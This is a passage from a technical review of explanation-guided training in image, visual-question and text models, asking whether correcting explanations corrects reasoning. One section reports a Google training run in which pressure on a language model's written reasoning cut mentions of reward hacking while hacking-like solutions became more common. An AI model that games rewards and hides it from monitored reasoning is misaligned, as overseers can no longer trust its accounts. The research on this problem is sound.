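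ALIGN trains a second network, the masker, alongside the classifier. The masker receives an image $x$ and produces a mask $M$ with values between 0 and 1. If $f_y$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class, the main part of the masker's loss is

$$L_{\text{dist}} = \Big(f_y(x \odot M) - f_y\big(x \odot (1-M)\big) - 1\Big)^2$$

This loss is low if the classifier recognises the class from the masked region alone but not from the rest of the image. Two other penalties keep the mask small and smooth. Training alternates between the two networks. The masker improves its mask while the classifier stays fixed, and then the classifier learns to classify the image and to bring its Grad-CAM map closer to the mask.

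This requires no masks from people and no description of the object. But the masker learns what is relevant from the classifier, which may be using a shortcut. Suppose a classifier gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.9 when it sees only the water and 0.5 when it sees only the bird. A mask over the water has a loss of $(0.9 - 0.5 - 1)^2 = 0.36$, and a mask over the bird has a loss of $(0.5 - 0.9 - 1)^2 = 1.96$. The masker will therefore select the water, and the classifier will learn to rely on it even more. ALIGN's theoretical argument for better generalisation assumes that the mask separates the object from the background, and that assumption fails here.

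The tests on unfamiliar data gave mixed results, which suggests that masks a model learns from one source do not reliably help on others. The researchers trained models on photographs from one source and tested them on each of the others, comparing ALIGN with four other methods. On VLCS, ALIGN had the highest accuracy in 8 of the 12 combinations of training and test source. For example, a model trained on LabelMe classified 96.6% of the Caltech101 photographs correctly with ALIGN and 91.9% with the next best method. On Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photographs from four locations, ALIGN had the highest accuracy in only 1 of 12 combinations, although it had the highest AUC in 6.

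### Reusing masks that already exist

Some industries already have accurate masks because manufacturers and researchers mark defects in product photographs to check whether inspection software finds them. Rezvani Boroujeni, Saraf and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Attention Supervision for Defect Localization*, used such masks for training instead. Their photographs of glass bottles included 63 that showed a crack, a break or contamination and came with a mask.

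They also used 60 synthetic photographs of defective bottles from an image generator. With 209 photographs of good bottles, this made 332 images, of which 19% had a mask. For a real defect, the loss compares the mask with the average of the activation maps in the network's last convolutional layer. For a good bottle, it penalises strong activation anywhere. Synthetic images contribute only to the prediction loss, because they have no masks.

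The researchers trained four types of convolutional network, each from five random starting points, and held back some of the defective bottles for testing. They measured the chance that a random defect pixel has a higher value on the map than a random pixel outside the defect, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table gives the results for training with synthetic images.

| Network | Average activation map | Grad-CAM map |
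|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetB0 | 0.531 → 0.627 | 0.752 → 0.772 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.562 → 0.588 | 0.696 → 0.703 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.454 → 0.509 | 0.485 → 0.537 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.629 → 0.503 | 0.680 → 0.661 |

The average activation maps of EfficientNetB0 and ResNet-50 improved significantly. The largest relative gain, 18.7%, was for ResNet-50 without synthetic images, where the score rose from 0.464 to 0.550. Even 0.550 is only slightly better than guessing. The improvement carried over poorly to Grad-CAM, where only ResNet-50's gains were statistically significant.

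ConvNeXt-T did not benefit. Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues suggest this is because its last convolutional layer processes each activation map separately instead of combining them. The average of these maps is nearly flat, so it contains little information for the loss to use. ConvNeXt-T's Grad-CAM maps scored 0.877 when it trained on real images only, so the network did contain useful information about the defects. A method that supervises one kind of map may therefore work on one network and fail on another, however good the masks are.

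The masks did not significantly change how well any of the networks told good bottles from defective ones. But with five runs per network, the test could easily miss a moderate change, such as the drop in ResNet-50's AUC on real images from 0.834 to 0.774. Each run also evaluated the maps on only 9 to 12 defective bottles, and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons.

Reusing masks takes no extra annotation time, and people drew these masks for the same defects that the classifier has to find. But any mask used in training is no longer available for an independent test. PatchCore is a better tool for anyone who mainly wants to locate the defects. It learns what normal bottles look like and flags anything unusual, and it scored 0.983 on the same measure after training on the 209 good bottles, without any masks.

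## Does correcting the explanation correct the reasoning?

An explanation loss depends only on the model's explanation, so training can reduce it by changing what the model relies on, by changing the explanation alone, or by some of each. People can make a model's explanations look right without changing its decisions.

A penalty on a network's gradient can fall to zero without any change in the network's predictions. Suppose a network represents the background of a bird photograph as a number $b$, which is −1 for land and 1 for water, and computes the score for "waterbird" as $2b$. The gradient of the score is 2, so a penalty equal to the squared gradient is 4. If training changes the score to $3b - b^3$, every photograph still gets the same score as before, 2 for water and −2 for land. But the gradient is now $3 - 3b^2$, which is zero for both backgrounds, so the penalty is zero even though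 the score still depends entirely on the background.

Real networks don't necessarily behave like this. Much of the evidence on whether they do comes from visual question answering, where researchers have debated the question since 2020.

### HINT and questions about pictures

In visual question answering, a model receives a photograph and a question such as "What color are the bananas?" The answer "yellow" is usually right, so a model can do well without using the photograph. To expose this shortcut, Agrawal and colleagues rearranged an existing dataset in 2018 to create VQA-CP (for "changing priors"), in which the common answers differ between the training and test sets. For questions beginning "What sport", the most common answer might be "tennis" in training and "volleyball" in the test.

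In *Taking a HINT*, Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019) tried to make a model use the photograph by training it on human attention. The attention data came from an earlier study in which people saw a blurred photograph and a question, and sharpened parts of the photograph until they could answer. The data covered about 6% of the dataset.

The model they trained, UpDn, uses an object detector to divide each photograph into regions. HINT first gives each region $k$ a human importance score

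$$s_k = \frac{E_{\text{in}}}{E_{\text{in}} + E_{\text{out}}}$$

where $E_{\text{in}}$ and $E_{\text{out}}$ are the average human attention inside and outside the region. It then adapts Grad-CAM to compute the network's own importance score, $\alpha_k$, by adding up the gradients of the correct answer's score with respect to the region's features. The two kinds of score have different scales, so HINT compares only their rankings:

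$$L = \sum_{(r',\,r)} |\alpha_{r'} - \alpha_r| + \lambda L_{\text{task}}$$

The sum covers every pair of regions that the network ranks in the opposite order from people, and $L_{\text{task}}$ is the prediction loss. Suppose three regions have human scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and network scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3. People rank the first region above both others, but the network ranks it last, so the two pairs that include it add 0.4 and 0.2 to the loss. The remaining pair is in the right order and adds nothing.

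HINT raised accuracy from 39.49% to 46.73% on the VQA-CP test set and from 62.85% to 63.38% on VQA v2, the standard version of the dataset. The rank correlation between the network's importance scores and human attention rose from −0.09 to 0.18, which is still weak.

Applying the same ranking loss to UpDn's attention weights left accuracy on VQA-CP at 39.37%. Selvaraju and colleagues argue that the layers after the attention step can still ignore the photograph. They also hid one region at a time and measured how much the answer's score changed. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.48 with gradients and 0.10 with attention weights, which fits the earlier doubts about attention as an explanation.

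"Taking a HINT" concludes that HINT makes a model right for the right reasons. But the gains on VQA-CP varied widely by question type. Accuracy on yes-or-no questions rose from 45.21% to 67.27%, while accuracy on questions with numerical answers fell from 11.96% to 10.61%. On all other questions it rose by about three points.

### Random regions work just as well

*A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) repeated the HINT training with the wrong regions. One version reversed the human scores, so the network learned to rely on the regions people had ignored. Another gave each region a random score. A third changed the random scores on every pass through the data, so there was no consistent target to learn.

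| Guidance | VQA-CP, training set | VQA-CP, test set | VQA v2, validation set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0% | 40.1% | 64.4% |
| Relevant regions | 73.9% | 48.2% | 61.3% |
| Irrelevant regions | 71.2% | 48.0% | 60.3% |
| Random regions, fixed | 72.0% | 48.1% | 59.5% |
| Random regions, changing | 71.9% | 48.1% | 59.4% |

The differences in test accuracy between the four guided versions were not statistically significant. A related method by Wu and Mooney showed the same pattern, with a test accuracy of 49.1% or 49.2% in every version.

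Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gains to regularization. "No" is a more common answer than "yes" in the VQA-CP training set but less common in the test set, so anything that weakens the model's tendency to answer "no" improves its test score. The extra loss weakened this tendency by disrupting what the model had learned, which also lowered training accuracy by 10 points or more.

To test this account, they replaced the explanation loss with a penalty that used no regions and pushed the scores of all answers, including the correct one, towards zero. Applying it to 1% of the training data raised test accuracy to 48.9%, slightly higher than with HINT. Accuracy on yes-or-no questions was 41.1% without guidance, 65.2% with the relevant regions, 66.9% with fixed random regions and 69.8% with this penalty.

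Selvaraju and colleagues reported a small gain on VQA v2 rather than a drop because they fine-tuned on its whole training set. Shrestha and colleagues used only the examples with human annotations, as both teams had done for VQA-CP.

The relevant regions did have some effect on the explanations. The rank correlation with human attention was 0.011 without guidance, 0.051 with fixed random regions and 0.102 with relevant ones. The relevant regions also changed some answers. The two random versions were right or wrong on the same questions 96.9% of the time, but the relevant version matched each of them only about 91% of the time. These changes cancelled out, so overall accuracy did not improve. Even with the relevant regions, the region with the most influence on a correct answer was outside the three most relevant ones in 70% of cases.

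So HINT may have changed the model's reasoning a little, but its higher score on VQA-CP is no evidence of that.

### VisFIS: training on behaviour as well as explanations

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, showed that human annotations can help if training uses them in more ways. Their method adds four terms to the prediction loss:

$$L = \lambda_1 L_{\text{task}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{suff}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{unc}} + \lambda_4 L_{\text{align}} + \lambda_5 L_{\text{inv}}$$

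Two of these terms apply to the model's answers on altered images. The sufficiency term $L_{\text{suff}}$ trains the model to answer correctly when only the relevant regions are visible. The uncertainty term $L_{\text{unc}}$ trains it to give every answer the same probability when only irrelevant regions are visible, since it has no evidence for any of them. To hide a region, the researchers replace all its features with −1.

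The other two terms are explanation losses. $L_{\text{align}}$ rewards model attributions that are similar to the human importance scores, and the invariance term $L_{\text{inv}}$ penalises attribution to irrelevant regions, much like the penalty of Ross and colleagues.

Ying and colleagues used three datasets. CLEVR-XAI consists of computer-generated scenes with exact masks for every question, while GQA and VQA-HAT contain real photographs. For each dataset, they made an ordinary test set and a shifted one with a different mix of question types. The table shows UpDn's accuracy.

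| Method | CLEVR-XAI: ordinary | Shifted | GQA: ordinary | Shifted | VQA-HAT: ordinary | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 71.4% | 36.8% | 51.8% | 31.8% | 37.5% | 28.8% |
| HINT | 71.3% | 38.0% | 51.4% | 32.0% | 36.9% | 27.4% |
| VisFIS | 72.8% | 43.8% | 54.8% | 34.9% | 38.8% | 31.2% |
| VisFIS with random regions | 69.7% | 33.3% | 49.8% | 29.9% | 37.2% | 27.5% |

VisFIS improved accuracy on all six test sets, and the gains disappeared with random regions. HINT made little difference, as Shrestha and colleagues' work would suggest.

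VisFIS did worse with random regions than with no guidance, so the gap between the last two rows exaggerates the benefit of the human annotations. A fairer comparison is with a model trained on images with random regions hidden, using a new selection each time. That model needs no annotations and reached 39.1% on the shifted CLEVR-XAI test, 4.7 points below VisFIS with human annotations.

The researchers also replaced the human annotations with random regions in one of the four terms at a time. On the shifted CLEVR-XAI test, accuracy fell from 43.8% to 36.7% when the sufficiency term used random regions and to 39.6% when the alignment term did. It did not fall when the invariance term did (44.2%). The sufficiency term, which depended most on correct annotations, trains the model on altered images rather than correcting its explanations. The alignment term is better evidence for explanation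 losses, because it alone raised shifted accuracy from 36.8% to 41.6%.

### When agreement predicts accuracy

If guidance works by making models reason more like people, models whose explanations agree better with human annotations should be more accurate. On CLEVR-XAI, Ying and colleagues found only a weak correlation between average agreement and accuracy across models, 0.14 with a margin of error of 0.19.

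They then examined about four million predictions and grouped them by how faithful the explanation was. In the most faithful group by the sufficiency measure, keeping only the regions the explanation highlighted lowered the model's confidence by at most one percentage point. Among predictions with highly faithful explanations, the model was correct about 90% of the time when the explanation agreed most with the annotations, and about 12.5% of the time when it agreed least. Among those with unfaithful explanations, agreement had almost no relationship with accuracy.

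This pattern makes sense if faithful explanations show what the model used. A model that uses the relevant regions tends to be right, but a heat map that doesn't reflect what the model used gives little indication of whether it is right. Ying and colleagues note that the pattern is a correlation and may not be causal. It also comes from a mixture of guided and unguided models, so it does not show that guidance corrected wrong answers by getting models to use the relevant regions.

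The full method, VisFIS, even reduced agreement with the human scores. On a scale where 100 is a perfect rank correlation, the unguided model scored 28.8 and VisFIS 22.7. The model trained with only the alignment term scored 37.2, but its accuracy on shifted data was about two points lower than that of VisFIS, so someone who chose between these models by their heat maps would have rejected the most accurate one.

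### Controls for a convincing study

These experiments suggest several controls that would make it easier to tell whether guidance has changed a model's reasoning.

Training with random masks tests whether the content of the annotations matters. The random masks should match the human masks in number and size, because a loss on a few pixels disturbs training less than a loss on half the image. Random masks can also do harm, as they did with VisFIS, so the comparison needs an unguided model too, and preferably one trained with a regularizer that uses no annotations. Stacey and colleagues ran this kind of control on text by shuffling their attention targets.

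Removing the supposed shortcut directly tests whether the model relies on it. In Waterbirds, one could replace the water behind a bird with land and see whether the answer changes. For a question about the color of bananas, the shortcut is in the words, so one would keep the question and make the bananas in the image green.

Swapping also avoids unnatural blank areas, which can substantially affect a model's accuracy. When only the relevant regions were visible in the *VisFIS* experiments, the unguided model answered 48.8% of the CLEVR-XAI questions correctly and VisFIS answered 76.7%. A model trained with random regions hidden reached 73.6%, so most of the improvement may come from familiarity with missing regions.

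**A different attribution method** helps detect changes that affect only the explanation used in training. In the example at the start of this section, the gradient of $3b - b^3$ is zero for both backgrounds. Integrated gradients from land to water give an attribution of $2 - (-2) = 4$, which shows that the model still relies on the background. Ying and colleagues trained VisFIS on gradients but measured agreement and faithfulness on CLEVR-XAI by hiding every region except one and recording the model's output. Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues improved their defect detectors' activation maps, but the improvement carried over poorly to Grad-CAM, which shows why checking with a second method is necessary.

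**Data where the shortcut fails** show whether the model can do without it, as in the Waterbirds tests. Such data can also mislead, as VQA-CP shows. When the test set reverses the training pattern, a model can score higher just by following that pattern less. If half of the correct answers to yes-or-no questions were "yes", a model that ignored the photograph would score 50% however often it answered "yes", and a model could do better only by using the photograph. Shrestha and colleagues also recommend reporting training accuracy, because a model that has learned to use the photograph should not get much worse on its training set.

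Ying and colleagues tested whether they could predict a model's accuracy on shifted data using only the ordinary CLEVR-XAI test set. On that set, they measured how well models answered from the relevant regions, how unsure they were without those regions, and how little the irrelevant regions affected them. Ordinary accuracy alone had a correlation of 0.863 with shifted accuracy. Adding the three measures of reasoning did not improve the prediction, giving a correlation of 0.852.

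### Sanity checks for the explainer

A study of guidance also depends on an explainer that responds to what the model has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests of this. The first replaces the network's learned parameters with random ones, starting with the output layer and working back towards the input. If the attribution map hardly changes, it cannot be explaining what the network learned. The second test shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

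Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests, but guided backpropagation failed, both alone and combined with Grad-CAM. Guided backpropagation's maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the shapes in an image and needs no training.

Integrated gradients and input times gradient gave mixed results. After the parameters in several groups of layers were randomized, the maps still showed the shape of a bird, probably because both methods multiply the gradient by values from the image. A person comparing the old and new maps could easily miss the difference, but their rank correlation, with positive and negative values counted separately, fell to about zero almost immediately.

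The tests can rule out an explainer for explanation guidance. If a map barely depends on the network's parameters, training can do little to correct it, and any correction reveals little about the network. Passing the tests is much weaker evidence for an explainer than failing them is against it. In the bird example, the gradient depends on the parameters, so randomizing them would change it, but it misses the only feature the model uses.

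Researchers now routinely use these tests to evaluate attributions. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes both, and *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies them to networks that locate objects.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the methods it tested were sensitive to random parameters as long as the methods did not modify the gradients. It also suggests that random parameters make a network's output less smooth and its gradients noisier. If so, a map may change partly because of this noise, not only because the network has lost what it learned.

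Passing this test shows only that the maps depend on the model's parameters, but some researchers conclude more from it. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found that a vision transformer's maps changed a lot when its parameters were randomized, and takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model uses.

### A parallel in written reasoning

Language models can also write out their reasoning before they answer. The model produces this explanation itself, whereas a separate formula computes attributions from the network. But training on this reasoning can go wrong in a similar way.

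Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. The report looked at reward hacking, which means taking shortcuts to get a high score without doing the task properly. Over the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent. The share of the model's shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

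Features of the model's solutions that are typical of reward hacking became 26% more common during the run, so the model was not becoming more honest in its work. In another, comparable Google run, where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This makes it likely that the pressure on the reasoning caused the model to mention shortcuts less often, though the run was small and not part of any production model.

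A language model can leave an idea out of its written reasoning and still act on it, but an attribution map is harder to change without changing the prediction, because both come from the same parameters. The Google run shows that training can remove the signs of a shortcut from an explanation while the shortcut becomes more common, but given this difference, it doesn't show that attribution losses usually fail.

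### Does global guidance escape the problem?

A description of the whole model is not necessarily faithful. An average of attributions has the same weaknesses as the individual attributions. If the gradient for the background is zero in every photograph, the average is zero too, even if the model uses the background.

Surrogates can be unfaithful in two ways. They may give different answers from the model, as when Wu and colleagues' tree disagreed with its network about almost one hospital patient in five. They may also give the same answers for different reasons. Suppose every waterbird in a dataset has webbed feet and appears on water, no landbird has webbed feet or appears on water, and a network uses only the water to classify them. A tree that uses only the feet would match the network on every photograph. An expert would approve of this tree, and a loss that favoured it over a tree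 based on water would leave the network's reliance on water uncorrected. The difference would show only in photographs where webbed feet and water don't occur together.

Global guidance corrects the reasoning directly when the explanation is the model itself, as with the editable word weights of the email classifier EluciDebug. Deleting a concept direction also changes the model's computation, though it may not remove the concept completely.

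Local methods can share some of this advantage because it comes from editing the computation. Attention weights are part of the computation, but they describe only one step, and the other steps can compensate for a change in them, as apparently happened when Selvaraju and colleagues supervised UpDn's attention. In EluciDebug, by contrast, a word can affect the answer only through its weight.

The same controls apply to other global methods, with random knowledge in place of random masks. Erion and colleagues, for example, tried a random gene graph and found no significant improvement. Their gain with the real graph is therefore better evidence that the human knowledge mattered than HINT's gain on VQA-CP is. But the gain does not show that the guided model uses genes as biologists would.

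## What happens when local and global supervision are compared directly?

Few studies compare local and global supervision on the same task, and the two main ones don't isolate the difference between them. Joshi and colleagues compared rationales for individual texts with a word list for the whole task, but trained on both with the same per-sample loss. Popordanoska and colleagues had a supervisor correct a summary of the whole model, but compared this with methods in which nobody corrected an explanation.

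### Rationales against a word list

*ER-TEST* (Joshi et al.) trained BigBird, a language model for long texts, to tell whether a film review is positive or negative, using about 6,900 short excerpts from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST). In the local version, each excerpt had its own rationale. The task-wide version used a single list of 170,000 emotionally loaded words and phrases, merged from two existing lists, AFINN and SenticNet. A word on the list counted as relevant wherever it appeared, and every other word as irrelevant. About 93% of the excerpts contained at least one listed word.

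The researchers tried several losses, and the mean absolute error, or L1 loss, worked best on this task. They rescaled the attributions to lie between 0 and 1, and set the target to 1 for a relevant word and 0 for any other. Suppose the words of "a truly dreadful film" have attributions of 0.6, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9. If an annotator marked "truly" and "dreadful", the loss is (0.6 + 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.9)/4 = 0.6. If only "dreadful" is on the word list, the loss is (0.6 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.9)/4 = 0.5. Both versions are local guidance because the loss applies to one review, and they differ only in whether the relevant words come from an annotator or a word list.

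Even the sources of the local and global supervision differ less than they seem to. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, explain that the SST rationales come from older annotations of each phrase's sentiment. Nobody marked the words specifically as reasons for a label. The rationales cover 46% of the words on average, so the rationales and the word list probably both mark much of the emotional vocabulary in a review.

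### Accuracy on unfamiliar reviews

The table shows accuracy on SST and on three datasets the model had not seen in training, using the mean absolute error. Each figure is averaged over three runs.

| Source of knowledge | Attribution | SST | Amazon products | Yelp restaurants | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 94.2% | 90.7% | 92.1% | 89.8% |
| Rationales | Input times gradient | 94.1% | 92.0% | 94.6% | 95.5% |
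| Word list | Input times gradient | 94.5% | 92.0% | 94.1% | 95.8% |
| Rationales | Attention weights | 93.9% | 92.2% | 94.8% | 96.2% |
| Word list | Attention weights | 94.4% | 91.7% | 94.7% | 94.3% |

Guidance made little difference on SST, and accuracy on the unfamiliar datasets rose by about the same amount with the word list as with the rationales. Joshi and colleagues suggest that the word list sometimes did better because it contains general knowledge about sentiment, whereas the rationales are specific to SST.

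These gains are uncertain. The unguided model's accuracy on long film reviews had a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points between runs. Applying Welch's t-test, which the researchers used, to the published averages and standard deviations gives a p-value above 0.1 for both input-times-gradient gains on these reviews. The 0.3-point difference between rationales and the word list is far smaller than the variation between runs.

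The second test used contrast sets, which people make by editing a real example so that its correct label changes. Replacing "dreadful" with "delightful" would do this to the review above. The model gets credit only if it classifies the original and every edited version correctly. With input times gradient, this consistency score was 73.9% without guidance, 81.5% with rationales and 83.5% with the word list. But the published word-list score, 83.47% with a standard deviation of 0.47, is exactly the same for attention weights. Separately trained sets of models would rarely match so closely, so one of the entries may be a copying error.

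The third test measured specific language skills with artificial sentences about flights. Some contained typing errors, for example, and others had a changed place name or a reversed meaning. With rationales, models trained with three of the four combinations of attribution and loss that the researchers describe as working well elsewhere made fewer errors on average than the unguided model. With the word list, only the model trained with attention weights and the mean absolute error did. Joshi and colleagues suspect that a general word list can hurt a model's performance on harder examples that require more specific knowledge. If a list contains "bad" but not "not", for example, the target for "not bad" trains the model to ignore "not", even though it reverses the meaning.

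A word list can also make a model less fair. In a separate experiment on hate speech, Joshi and colleagues used a list of identity terms that the model should ignore. The gaps in false positive rates added up to 1.11 without guidance and 2.18 with a squared-error loss. Liu and Avci had almost eliminated such gaps with a similar list. The results may differ because Liu and Avci's loss did not constrain the attributions of words outside the list, whereas Joshi and colleagues set the targets for those words to 1, which trained the model to treat even "the" and "of" as important. A loss that only required important words to rank above unimportant ones reduced the total to 0.56.

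### Do the gains hold up over more runs?

Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, trained a version of BigBird on SST with the same attributions and loss, but ran each experiment 15 times. They tested rationales only. Guidance on input times gradient barely changed the F1 score on the long film reviews (91.0 to 91.1), while guidance on attention weights raised it to 93.1. They attribute much of the average improvement on unfamiliar data to guided models having fewer bad runs.

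Lee, Kadakia and colleagues (2022), in *XMD*, also trained BigBird on SST. Their unguided model classified 82.0% of the long film reviews correctly, and guiding it with rationales raised this to 94.0% or 94.5%, depending on the loss. This gain of about 12 points is much bigger than the one in *ER-TEST*, mostly because the unguided model scored lower in *XMD*. The guided models performed about equally well in both studies.

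Ferreira and colleagues also checked whether guided models relied more on the marked words. After guidance on attention weights, agreement between those weights and the marked words rose from 35.6 to 78.6, where 100 is perfect. But agreement barely changed, from 58.5 to 58.4, when measured with DecompX, an attribution method that follows information through all the layers. They conclude that the model had learned to satisfy the explanation loss in its top layer without much change in which words it relied on. When they forced the explanation loss on input times gradient close to its minimum, agreement rose under every attribution method they tried, but the F1 score on the long film reviews fell to 75.8.

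If accuracy can rise without the model relying more on the marked words, rationales and a word list could give similar results without containing equally good knowledge. Both may just make training more stable. Training with a random word list of the same length would test this, but *ER-TEST* did not include that comparison.

Ferreira and colleagues use "local" for attributions taken from one layer of the network and "global" for those that combine many layers. Both kinds explain single predictions, so every model in the study had local guidance in this report's sense, and the study does not compare local with global guidance.

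### The cost of rationales

To measure how long annotation takes, Joshi and colleagues asked 178 crowdworkers to annotate 200 SST excerpts. On average, labelling an excerpt took 141 seconds, marking a rationale for an already labelled excerpt took 110 seconds, and doing both took 263 seconds. At 110 seconds per excerpt, one person would need about 210 hours to mark rationales for the whole training set. The researchers did not measure how long it takes to make a word list, but theirs took little more work than merging existing lists.

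Annotation speed can depend on the tool. In a small test by Lee and colleagues, two graduate students took about 110 seconds per text to mark a rationale from scratch and about 60 seconds to correct the model's highlights.

Joshi and colleagues then compared what different amounts of annotation time would buy, starting from 1,000 labelled excerpts. They conclude that 30 minutes spent on rationales improved performance on unfamiliar data about as much as 24 hours spent on new labels. That would make 16 rationales worth as much as 615 labelled excerpts. The contrast-set results suggest a simpler explanation, which is that neither had much effect:

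| Annotation | Contrast-set consistency |
|---|---|
| None | 71.8% |
| 30 minutes of rationales | 72.2% |
| 24 hours of labels | 71.6% |
| 24 hours of rationales | 73.4% |
| 48 hours of labels | 77.1% |
| 48 hours of labels with rationales | 78.7% |

All but the last two figures have standard deviations of more than four points. The study also reports a result for 48 hours of rationales alone, but it is identical to the 24-hour result. People could mark more than 1,500 rationales in 48 hours, but the starting set had only 1,000 excerpts.

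Another way to save time is to annotate only some of the texts. Accuracy on the long film reviews was 92.4% when a random 5% of the excerpts had rationales, 86.2% when 15% did, 89.8% when 50% did and 95.5% when all of them did. Adding rationales should not lower accuracy and then raise it again, so much of this pattern is probably chance.

Choosing excerpts where even the unguided model's highest attributions were low worked best. With rationales for 5% of excerpts, chosen this way, accuracy was 96.5%, about the same as with the word list. Marking those rationales would take roughly 11 hours. But on the artificial sentences about flights, guidance beat the unguided model only when every excerpt had a rationale. So a few well-chosen rationales may match a word list on ordinary reviews without teaching the model subtler features of language.

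### Correcting a summary of the model

Popordanoska and colleagues gave the supervisor a global explanation to work with. Their method, explanatory guided learning, starts with a small labelled training set and repeats these steps:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled examples.
2. Fit a decision tree that imitates the classifier, and turn it into a set of rules, usually between 5 and 30.
3. Show the rules to a supervisor, who looks for an example that a rule gets wrong.
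4. Add this example to the training set with its correct label.

One rule from a dataset of hepatitis patients predicted death for anyone aged between 38.5 and 48.5 whose level of alkaline phosphatase, a liver enzyme, was above 73. If a doctor knew of a patient who met these conditions but survived, they could offer that patient as a counterexample. Checking a few dozen rules can be quicker than checking thousands of predictions.

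The supervisor corrects the model through new labelled examples, which the explanation helps to find, and the method has no explanation loss. This makes it a broader kind of global guidance than methods that penalise average attributions or complicated trees.

A correction can also go wrong if the rules don't match the classifier. Popordanoska and colleagues derive a limit on the damage. Let $h$ be the classifier and $g$ its explanation, let $h^*$ be a perfect classifier and $g^*$ the explanation of that, and let $L$ be the share of cases on which two of them disagree. Then

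$$L(h, h^*) \;\le\; L(h, g) + L(g, g^*) + L(g^*, h^*) \;\le\; L(g, g^*) + 2\rho$$

where $\rho$ is the largest disagreement between any classifier and its explanation. If $\rho$ is 10%, a supervisor who corrects the explanation perfectly, so that $g = g^*$, can still be left with a classifier that is wrong in up to 20% of cases. More detailed rules would reduce $\rho$ but take longer to read.

### Narrative bias

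The main argument for showing people the whole model is that local supervision can miss mistakes the model makes with high confidence. In active learning, the model selects the examples that people label, typically those with the least certain predictions. Explanatory active learning also lets people correct a local explanation of each selected example, but the model still can't select examples to expose its confident mistakes. Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020), in *Toward Machine-Guided, Human-Initiated Explanatory Interactive Learning*, an earlier account of the method, describe how this can mislead the supervisor, a problem they call narrative bias. The model keeps selecting examples from regions it has already sampled and gradually does well on them, which gives the impression that it does well everywhere.

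The example dataset has 941 blue points and 100 red ones. The red points form 25 clusters on a grid, and the blue points fill the space between them. When a classifier is trained on a few points, they cover only a few red clusters, and it confidently labels the rest blue. Active learning then keeps selecting points at the edges of the clusters already found, and after 140 queries it has still missed most of the others. A summary of the whole model can show that it labels a large area blue, and a supervisor who knows of red points there can supply one as a training example.

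An alternative is to test the model on a separate set of labelled examples. This would correct the false impression of overall accuracy, as long as the set included enough red points. But Popordanoska and colleagues argue that such a test would not convey the same information as a global explanation. A single score would not describe the regions where the model fails, and the supervisor needs that description to choose the next example.

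### How well explanatory guided learning worked

In later work, Popordanoska and colleagues measured narrative bias as the model's F1 score on the selected examples minus its F1 score on the test set. A positive value means the examples make the model look better than it is. The table shows the results for the red and blue points, averaged over 100 rounds of training.

| Method | Who chooses the example | Explanation shown | F1 | Bias |
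|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanatory guided learning | Supervisor | Rules for the whole model | 0.70 | −0.69 |
| Guided learning | Supervisor | None | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| Active learning, uncertain examples | Model | None | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| Active learning, uncertain and typical examples | Model | None | 0.55 | 0.30 |

Explanatory guided learning did less well on 15 real datasets, where it had the highest or joint highest F1 score on eight and the lowest on four. The researchers then planted confident mistakes in these datasets by dividing each into 100 clusters and flipping the labels in ten of them. This should have favoured the method, but it came first or joint first on only seven of the 15. On a dataset of banknotes, it scored 0.77, compared with 0.85 for the better form of active learning.

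The supervisor in all these experiments was a computer program with access to the correct labels. It looked for the rule with the lowest F1 score and returned a random mistake that the rule covered. This makes the bias score nearly meaningless for explanatory guided learning. If every selected example is a mistake, the F1 score on those examples is zero, so the bias is just the negative of the test F1 score. In nine of the 16 original datasets, counting the red and blue points, the published bias is within 0.01 of that value. The researchers say that a low value for their method means only that the explanation helped to find bad mistakes.

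The same design may explain part of the gain in F1. Explanatory guided learning received a known mistake in almost every round, while the other methods received whichever examples they selected. A fairer test would include a supervisor who returns random mistakes without using any rules.

The experiments with a less attentive supervisor bear on this question. The program chose rule $i$ with probability

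$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\theta m_i}}{\sum_j e^{\theta m_j}}$$

where $m_i$ is one minus the rule's F1 score and $\theta$ sets how attentive the supervisor is. With two rules that score 0.9 and 0.6, the program picks the worse one 95% of the time when $\theta$ is 10, but only 57% of the time when $\theta$ is 1. Lowering $\theta$ from 100 to 10 hardly reduced performance on the red and blue points or the banknotes, and on a third dataset, of German loan applicants, performance improved. The method is therefore robust to some inattention, but this also suggests that finding the worst rule was less important than supplying a mistake.

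The results also do not show that global explanations work better than local ones, because the active learning methods in the comparison received only labels. Explanatory active learning, which lets people correct local explanations, already existed but was not included.

### Real people and simulated ones

A program that always recognises a faulty rule is probably a better supervisor than a person. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) tested how far simulated users differ from real ones in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*. Their simulated users were machine-learning models trained to answer the questions that people were asked, using the same explanations.

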